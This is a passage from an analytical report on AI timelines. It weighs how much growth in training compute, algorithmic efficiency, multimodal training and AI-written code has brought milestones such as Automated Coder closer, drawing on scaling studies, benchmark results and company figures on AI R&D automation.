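Researchers broadly agree on how fast training compute has grown. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4x a year over the past decade, doubling every six months. It attributes this to hardware that delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year and to investment that grows about 2.5 times a year. Because the rate has been roughly steady, a forecaster who extrapolated it had no reason to be surprised by the growth that followed.

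The estimates for algorithmic efficiency vary far more. Genewein and colleagues cite rates of 3x to 6x a year and conservatively put growth in effective compute at about 10x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving its author's views, not the institute's, collects estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

Researchers usually reach these numbers in one of two ways. Some choose a level of capability and track how much compute successive models needed to reach it. Few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. One trend line fitted this way implied an improvement of 30,000x a year. Others fit a statistical model to the compute, capability and release date of many AI systems at once. This typically assumes, falsely, that every company has equally good software at any given time. According to the researcher Parker Whitfill, correcting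 that assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

Comparing individual models gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. From this, Epoch AI estimates an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. The post's best estimate for all of training, including the stages after pretraining, is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. This estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

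These estimates determine how much of the progress belongs to larger runs. Compute and efficiency multiply, so their shares have to be calculated with logarithms. If compute grows 4.5x a year, slightly above the estimates given here, and efficiency grows 3x, then the share from compute is

ln 4.5 ÷ (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.50 ÷ 2.60 ≈ 58%

The remaining 42% comes from efficiency. The table keeps compute growth at 4.5x and changes only the estimate for efficiency.

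| Efficiency growth a year | Effective-compute growth a year | Share from compute | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9x | 68% | 32% |
| 3x | 13.5x | 58% | 42% |
| 6x | 27x | 46% | 54% |
| 10x | 45x | 40% | 60% |
| 50x | 225x | 28% | 72% |

The balance changes if efficiency also grows 4.5x a year, which is well within Epoch AI's range. Current evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether larger runs contributed more than half of the growth.

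### When better algorithms need more compute

The table also assumes that compute and efficiency are independent, so that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption was wrong for the improvements that mattered most.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute training needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the common language model design before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so this method overstates the combined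 effect of the improvements.

The researchers found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, gained a larger advantage over the LSTM as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, the researchers estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer made training 352 times as compute-efficient.

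Correcting the balance between model size and data gave a further 3.7x gain at that scale. The two changes that depend on scale, combined with 2.6x from all the other changes, give an overall gain of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Those two changes account for 88% of the overall gain in logarithmic terms.

If the same 88% applied to efficiency growth of 3x a year, the 58–42 division would become a three-way one:

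- 58% of effective-compute growth would come from compute alone;
- up to 37% would come from better methods whose benefits grew with the size of the run;
- about 5% would come from improvements that work equally well at any size.

The middle share is due to both the extra compute and the Transformer, because each would have contributed much less without the other. The 37% is an upper limit on this overlap, since the Transformer also helped in small runs.

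Some of the progress usually credited to algorithms would not have happened without larger training runs, which strengthens the case for scaling in one respect. This dependence also makes forecasts more fragile, because if compute growth slowed, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and forecasters could not rely on it to compensate.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. They studied a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a method in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who measures progress against an outdated design could predict gains that never appear relative to current models.

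The main weakness is the extrapolation, since the largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla. In a post about an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI objects that the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the runs the researchers tested, and that the strength of the scale effect might change with scale. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs.

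Better data is a rival explanation for the progress credited to larger training runs. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Qwen3 does better on benchmarks partly because its developers chose training data that resembles the benchmarks.

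Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on many combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. They measured this with fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, so the proportions could differ for programming.

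Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about 60,000 times fewer than Chinchilla's. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also doubt that efficiency was the main benefit of better designs. Large runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much model research made larger runs possible by addressing these problems. If they are right, the 3.7-fold figure understates what the new designs contributed.

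### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and some analysts attribute its unusually large improvement to a larger pretraining run. The improvement itself is fairly well documented. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress became 1.86 to 4.3 times faster, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the change.

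*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the result, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 153 and Mythos Preview scored 161. The models came out two months apart, and a gain of eight points had previously taken about six months. Anthropic cautions that the error bars are large and that choosing different benchmarks could change the size of the jump.

The cause is much less certain. Wiblin favours the size explanation, but he describes the claim that the model has about five times as many parameters as the previous generation as "word on the street". The same blog post cites leaked information about a new, larger class of model and reports finding no reliable estimates of the compute used. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as the earlier models. That would fit a model five times larger, though companies have other reasons for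 charging more.

If the rumour is true, size could explain most of the jump. Training a model with five times as many parameters on the same number of tokens takes five times the compute. Under the AI Futures Project's straight-line rule, a fivefold increase in effective compute would add about ten points if effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, but only about six if it normally grows 45-fold, as in the table's row for 10x efficiency growth. The observed eight points fall between these estimates, but this isn't evidence that capability follows effective compute, because the calculation assumes that it does.

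Wiblin reports that progress returned to its earlier rate over the following two months. This gives some support to this explanation, because he would expect that pattern if a larger model had produced a single step up. He acknowledges that two data points so close together cannot settle the matter.

In the system card it published with the model, Anthropic instead attributes the gains it could identify to advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. It withheld the details because it considered them sensitive. An advance in pretraining might have made a larger run worthwhile, or the advances might have had nothing to do with size.

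Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that reinforcement learning explains the striking improvement in hacking. He thinks Mythos Preview was probably the first model that Anthropic seriously trained to find and defend against cyberattacks. This is also a guess, but it could be right about cybersecurity even if size explains the broader improvement.

The jump put Anthropic's models three or four months ahead of their trend. Even if model size caused all of it, a forecast that extended the trend would move by only about that much. Wiblin expects similar jumps every year or two as companies train new, larger models from scratch. If earlier models of this kind helped to create the existing trend, the trend's average rate already includes some of those jumps.

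The result matters more to anyone who believed that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* listed as an open question whether the returns from pretraining were "mostly dead". If the size explanation is correct, Mythos Preview is evidence that those returns had continued.

### Limited data and the case of GPT-5

One objection to the case for scaling is that developers will run out of text. The rule proposed by Hoffmann and colleagues strengthens this objection, because it requires ten times the data for a hundred times the compute. Under the loss formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.947 if the data were fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens. Increasing model size and data together would give a lower loss with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

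Filtering cannot solve the problem indefinitely. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. Strict selection leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text dozens of times, which they note works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Images, video and AI-written text could add to the supply. AI companies already use AI-written text widely, but Patel and Han did not test how well it works. They have no particular reason to think it works poorly, but if it does, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful that models can generate useful data by interacting with simulations and the real world.

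A shortage of data would affect how long scaling can continue, but not what larger runs have already contributed. It would matter more for a forecast that relies on pretraining growing at its past rate until 2030 than for a forecast that the milestone will arrive by 2028.

The other objection is that capabilities have recently improved without larger training runs. Outside analysts think that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Yet Wiblin describes GPT-5 as exactly on the existing capabilities trend. Epoch AI similarly notes that capabilities across the industry improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. It considers better data a likelier explanation than algorithms that depend on scale, because those algorithms would have needed larger runs to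 produce further gains.

Supporters of the scaling case can reply that OpenAI had moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where the same amount of extra compute then produced larger gains. A smaller total, used more effectively, could still produce a better model, and effective compute would have grown even though raw compute fell. But supporters who make this reply give up part of their original claim, because larger runs cannot explain that year's progress if the largest runs did not grow.

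The claim that scaling shortened timelines is harder to test when scale is measured by effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in efficiency. Analysts can estimate training compute from a company's chips and the length of a run, but they mostly infer efficiency from how capable the finished model is. If they attribute every improvement that came without a larger run to greater efficiency, capability will always appear to follow effective compute. The narrower claim that larger training runs shortened timelines is easier to check, and it has better support for the years up to GPT-4 than for 2025.

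## The case that multimodal capability shortened timelines

Multimodal capability could bring a milestone closer in four ways. Developers could train on images and video when good text runs short. Learning from one kind of data might make a model better at another. Models could operate screens and machines. They could also meet milestone definitions that require sight or hearing. The evidence is better for the last two, because training on images and video has so far done little to improve how models handle text.

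### More data to train on

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) says that high-quality text is close to running out, while the visual world offers an endless supply of data. If a model could learn from video what it would otherwise have learned from more text, this would remove one of the main limits on scaling.

Their own experiments give little sign that it can. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus about as much video. The second model predicted ordinary web text only slightly better than the first and did slightly worse on a collection of notes unlike its training text. By the loss formula fitted to web pages, doubling the text would have cut the loss due to limited data by about a fifth. Video was a poor substitute for more text, though it did almost no harm, which is useful to a developer who wants a model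 that can handle visual input.

Images also lose value quickly when a model trains on them repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a second pass over the same images is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, and a third pass only 23%. Repeating images can therefore only partly make up for a shortage of good ones. Earlier work had found that developers can repeat text up to four times with little loss.

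Some skills also require a particular kind of data. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, which is impossible from either alone. The networks learned to do this only from examples that paired a picture with a recording, and they made no progress until they had seen roughly 2,900 different pairs, many of them repeatedly. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings did not help. These networks were tiny, but if large models behave similarly, they can learn less from the world's video than its volume suggests.

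### Whether images and sound improve a model's text

The best theoretical reason to expect a benefit comes from Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They converted seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code, into tokens and ran over 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. For seven pairs of data types, they compared a model trained half on each with two separate models that had each seen only one. They extended the text-only scaling law to describe the result:

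joint loss = average of the two separate losses − *C* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵃ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵇ

*C* is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms are the penalties for making them compete for the same model, and they shrink as the number of parameters *N* and the total number of tokens *D* grow. Two kinds of data that interfere in a small model can therefore help each other in a large one. The researchers call the point where *C* equals the sum of the two penalties the competition barrier.

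For speech and text, the formula predicted that matching the separate models with the least compute would take about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the separate models. The prediction extrapolated well beyond the largest models used to fit the formula, which had 6.7 billion parameters. However, the researchers tested it only for speech and text, and the joint loss is an average over both. A model could therefore beat the separate models on this measure by getting much better at speech without getting any better at text or code.

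*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of how quickly multimodal models improve. The researchers trained 457 models from scratch on captioned images, documents that mix text with images, and plain text. They compared "early fusion", which feeds pieces of an image almost directly into the main network, with "late fusion", which first passes the image through a separate network. Late fusion had no inherent advantage, and early fusion did slightly better with small computing budgets.

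The formula for text also fitted these models:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*⁰·³⁰¹ + *B* ÷ *D*⁰·³³⁵

The exponents are close to those for text alone. Ten times the compute reduced the average loss by 10% to 11%, the same as for GPT-3. Multimodal training therefore seems to scale about as reliably as text training, but no faster. These curves do not show whether images make a model better at text.

Several studies in 2026 tested that more directly and found that mostly, training on text improves performance on images, rather than the reverse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, describes experiments that started with 50 billion tokens of visual data and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. The models improved on every category of visual question, especially those about charts and general knowledge. When the researchers started with text and added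 up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data, language scores fell slightly.

The captions may cause more of the decline than the images do. The Meta and Oxford researchers attribute most of it to the unusual text that accompanies images, and Tong and colleagues likewise found that captioned images hurt text prediction while plain video did not. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) similarly found good transfer between text and documents that mix text with images, but almost none between text and bare captions.

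Khandelwal and colleagues measured the cost of adding images most precisely. They ran 268 experiments with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. In their formula, images reduce the effective amount of text a model has learned from:

effective text = actual text × e^(−0.558 × share of images)

A model trained on a trillion tokens of text and 100 billion tokens of images (9.1% of the total) learns as if it had seen about 50 billion fewer tokens of text. Images also take up some of its capacity, so for text it behaves like a model about 4% smaller. Together, these effects are roughly equivalent to losing 9% of the training compute, and processing the image tokens uses another 10%. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer makes up the combined loss in less than two months.

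The exact numbers depend on how the researchers converted images into tokens, and they warn against treating the numbers as universal. Still, the results suggest that training a model to process images delays its progress on text by weeks at most and does not bring text-only milestones forward. Training on audio had almost no effect on text performance.

Text helped the models understand images, though it made them worse at generating images. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) builds on this relationship with a scaling law that predicts how well a model will answer questions about images from how capable its underlying language model was and how much multimodal data it then received. If the law is right, some of the recent progress in vision came from scaling up language models, and forecasters who count vision as a separate driver risk counting the same progress twice.

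### Operating a screen

The ability to use a computer like a person, by looking at the screen and moving the mouse, could matter for much more of the economy than coding does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks and estimated that, as of July 2025, time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or more. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. A 50-fold gap, for example, is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each.

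The OSWorld paper, which introduced the main test of visual computer use, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests poor vision or poor aim. But METR found an equally large gap on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying structure of a web page as text, so better vision alone might not have closed it. METR's estimate for OSWorld is also uncertain, because METR had only overall scores and had to assume that success falls with task length as quickly as it does in software.

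By June 2026 the best agents had nearly mastered the original OSWorld, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 83.5% on a corrected version. Epoch AI notes that a near-perfect score shows only that a model can do simple tasks on Linux, such as adding page numbers to a document, and that changes to the test make scores from different dates hard to compare.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a much harder test of 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, check it against email and bank records, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.8 scored highest but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

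OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on what looks like the same test. That is a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint an agent satisfies, whereas Opus 4.8's 20.6% is the share of tasks it completed perfectly. The two figures therefore don't show that performance more than tripled in three months. A task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent that satisfied 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero. In the run where it completed 20.6% of tasks, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%.

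Even the two partial scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for an August version of the test and only for the tasks that work without internet access.

| Model | Tasks | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, original version | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | All | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline only, August version | Not given | 65.7% |
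| Claude Opus 5 | Offline only, August version | Not given | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline only, August version | Not given | 72.6% |

In the last three rows, which are comparable, Astra scores about seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. A partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full-completion rate from zero to 72.6%. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. Qwen-CUA-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters and is described in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), completed slightly more tasks than Opus 4.8 but had a lower partial score.

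A rough calculation suggests that computer use has kept to its earlier trend. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took 1.6 hours and success rates fell with task length as METR assumed, completing 20.6% of the tasks would correspond to a time horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's figures imply a computer-use horizon of around two minutes in March 2025, so it has doubled every four to five months. Software horizons are still more than 30 times longer. The estimate could be off by a large factor, because the tests differ and some tasks that people find easy are hard for agents, but it gives no reason to think that computer use improved faster than METR's 2025 trend implied.

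Better vision made it possible for agents to attempt computer tasks, but finishing them now depends more on memory and judgement. OSWorld 2.0 found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but failed because they forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. Astra has since improved at the visual part, scoring 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

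Agents can also work without the screen. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) combines mouse clicks with typed commands that search files and run programs, whereas the main agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 typically used only the screen. If software companies make more of their products usable through text, AI could do office work with less reliance on vision.

### Robots, cars and video

There is less evidence on physical machines, and it suggests slower progress. METR's comparison included one physical task, driving, in which the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with about 13 months at the four-month rate for software. The figure covers one company's cars up to 2025, so it may not apply to factory or household robots, or to newer methods.

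Models do much better at answering questions about video. METR reported that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Questions about longer videos are not necessarily harder, so these scores do not establish an hour-long time horizon, and METR left video out of its main comparison. Answering questions about a video also does not require a model to act on what the video shows.

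Tong and colleagues tested a task closer to physical action. They gave a model a view of a scene and a movement described in words, and had it predict the next view. The model learned to do this mostly from general training on video and other data, and needed little footage recorded for navigation. If robots could learn the same way, developers could train them largely on ordinary video instead of expensive recordings of robots at work. That would be a good reason to shorten forecasts for physical milestones, but predicting what a camera will see after a turn is much easier than assembling something by hand.

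### LeCun's argument that text is not enough

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that systems trained mainly on text cannot reach human-level intelligence. Text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world, because writers assume that readers already know it. Long before they can read, children learn that unsupported objects fall. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through sight as the largest language models get from text.

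He thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. The system could then plan by comparing the likely results of different actions. It would have to learn its world model from sensory data such as video. Tong and colleagues, in a paper LeCun co-supervised, make a similar case when they call text "a lossy compression of reality".

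On this view, weak perception is a reason to expect longer timelines to human-level AI, and recent multimodal progress should shorten them only to a limited extent. LeCun objects to how current models learn as well as to their training data, and he prefers systems that predict abstract features of a scene to systems that predict every word or pixel. A language model that gets better at reading screens could still lack the kind of world model he has in mind.

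The argument is much weaker for a milestone like Automated Coder. Programs and their error messages are already text, and a coding agent can learn what its actions do by running the program. Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, a company could still automate its programming soon. If AI then sped up research on perception and robotics, broader milestones might also arrive sooner than his argument suggests.

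Recent results are more direct evidence against the view that models descended from language models cannot learn how an unfamiliar environment works. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by acting. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's set-up included features it had designed for managing long sessions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% for Astra with its own standard set-up, and even that score is hard to reconcile with that view. Astra also improved from 0.19 to 0.84 on a test of reading printed music for string quartets.

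These results do not refute LeCun's view. The puzzles take place in simple artificial worlds, without the friction, clutter and hidden objects of a real room. Leading models are also no longer trained on text alone, and Khandelwal and colleagues note that companies keep their data mixtures secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from images and video, which LeCun would expect to help, and how much from text or reinforcement learning.

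### Milestones that require perception

The common milestones vary widely in how much perception they require.

| Milestone | Perception or physical skill required |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Whatever mainly non-physical jobs require |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Mathematics questions from images of exam pages; *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen |
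| Metaculus, harder question | Images and audio during a two-hour Turing test; robotic assembly of a model car |
| High-level machine intelligence | Everything humans can do, including physical tasks |

Even for the Metaculus questions, an advance in vision brings the date forward only if it helps AI meet the last requirement sooner, because a system has to meet them all. Suppose AI would pass the long Turing test in 2029 and assemble the model car in 2033. Passing the Turing test two years sooner would leave the milestone at 2033, but assembling the car two years sooner would move it to 2031.

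Robotics may therefore explain part of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus medians in July 2026, but not necessarily all of it, because the harder question also has a more demanding Turing test. Better vision could still contribute a little to reaching Automated Coder, by helping with tasks such as checking how a web page looks.

No forecaster appears to have published an estimate of how much multimodal capability changed their timeline. The closest is the unconfirmed explanation that links the 2022 fall in Metaculus forecasts to multimodal capability. The forecasters who explained their revisions in 2025 and 2026 gave other reasons.

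The forecast revisions offer a weak test of whether multimodal progress was an important cause of shorter timelines in 2026. If it was, forecasts that depend on perception should have moved at least as much as those that do not. Between January and July, the median for Metaculus's harder question moved 13 months earlier. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for Automated Coder, which depends least on perception, moved more, by about a year and a half between December and April. Different people made these forecasts over different periods, so the comparison cannot rule out a contribution from multimodal capability.

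## The case that AI-written code is shortening timelines

AI companies have worked especially hard to automate programming, the skill that defines Automated Coder. People who think AI-written code is shortening timelines argue that AI already does much of the work of building AI, that its share grows every few months, and that this will make AI improve faster. If the process went far enough, an AI system could design and train its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

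Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project each make a version of this argument. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that handing more of AI development to AI is speeding up the company's work. They say that full recursive self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable. They expect that, for now, AI will do most of the work while people choose research directions and judge the results.

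OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company described its progress the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The AI Futures Project has gone furthest in using this argument to forecast dates, with a mathematical model in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

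### Coding as evidence and coding as a cause

The argument claims both that AI's skill at programming is evidence that AI research will soon be automated, and that AI-written code already makes AI improve faster. If a company sold a coding model to customers but banned its own researchers from using it, the model would still be evidence of how close automation was, but it would not bring automation closer at that company.

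In his spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that more useful AI speeds up AI progress and is also a sign that other milestones are closer. Partly for this reason, he expected progress in 2026 to be noticeably faster than in 2025, having previously expected it to be slightly slower.

AI's skill at programming is direct evidence about the Automated Coder milestone, but it is evidence about the full automation of AI research only if it carries over to the rest of the job. Wiblin doubts that it carries over reliably, because other parts of research are messier than code and could lag behind by many years. Kokotajlo is more optimistic. In December 2025 he guessed that by the time AI agents made coding ten or a hundred times faster, their research taste would be improving significantly too.

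Two groups have tested models' research taste directly. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

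The improvement is more informative than the 64%, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better. In another 127 cases, where the human choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment shows that AI can do parts of research beyond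 coding, at least when success is as easy to score as it is in programming.

The two claims can also lead a forecaster to count the same progress twice. If AI is already speeding up research, recent trends include its help, and a forecaster who extends those trends and then adds that help again will predict dates that are too early. The AI Futures Project found this problem in its own model, which assumed that current AI progress matched the rate human researchers would have achieved alone. It removed the assumption in August 2026 because AI's contribution had become too large to ignore.

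### What the companies report

The best-known figures are for the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

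These percentages depend on what each company counts. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase. The company considers its 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of the lines Claude writes and the remainder includes code generated by other software.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the two levels that matter most at present:

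- at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction;
- at AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No area the company measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. The index describes how people and AI divide the work, so a task can move from AL3 to AL4 because AI needs less guidance, even if it takes just as long to finish.

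Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The company warns against reading it as a real-world speedup. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same code. It is strong evidence that AI has improved at this kind of task, though only weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic's research now goes.

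OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition without doing those longer tasks reliably. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the result as several agents working in parallel on limited pieces of a project, while people decide what needs doing. It adds that OpenAI's figures measure how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

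The companies reported each of these figures themselves, and they benefit commercially from appearing to have capable AI. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public evidence about the automation of AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores cannot replace the missing information because they may not reflect how much work companies have automated. They propose also tracking other measures, such as capital's share of research spending. If AI were replacing researchers, companies would probably spend relatively more on computing and less on salaries. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor some of its key measures.

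### From a share of code to a speedup

How much AI speeds up engineers' work depends not only on the share of code it writes, but also on how much of their time goes to writing code and how long they spend checking the AI's code. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code, and AI takes over 80% of that writing. If the AI's code needs no checking, she finishes the same work in 60% of the time, a speedup of about 1.7x. If checking takes half as long as writing the code would have, the speedup is 1.25x. If it takes just as long, there is no speedup.

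Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude look for bugs in proposed changes before they are merged.

Lines of code per engineer is not a much better measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 20% would be about 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers probably aren't writing more code by hand than they used to, so automatically generated code and gaps in the tracking must account for much of that 20%.

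Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of staff time. They were probably worth less to the company than four years of work on its main priorities.

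Anthropic's closest estimate of coding uplift comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across its research teams. Respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

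### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures model includes both AI's ability to write code and the effect of that code on AI progress. It works as a loop:

1. Effective compute determines how capable a company's best AI is.
2. More capable AI can do a larger share of the company's coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve, which the group sets so that it reaches 100% instead of levelling off just below.
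3. The model adds AI's coding work to that of the human engineers. The total, compared with what the engineers could do alone, gives the coding uplift.
4. Faster coding lets the company carry out experiments sooner. Research output also depends on how much compute is available for those experiments and on the research taste of the people or AI choosing them.
5. Research output raises algorithmic efficiency, though each further gain takes more research than the last.
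6. Once the company has trained a new model with the better methods, effective compute is higher and the loop begins again.

Training compute and human staff also grow for reasons outside the loop, so in this model AI would improve even if it gave researchers no help. How much the loop adds to that progress depends mostly on steps 4 and 5.

In the model, the stage after Automated Coder is automating research taste, which leads to a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends partly on how good AI's research taste already is when coding is fully automated.

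The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. METR counts 33 parameters in the model, compared with eight in its own simpler one, and warns that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

### Why the 2025 model gave later dates than AI 2027

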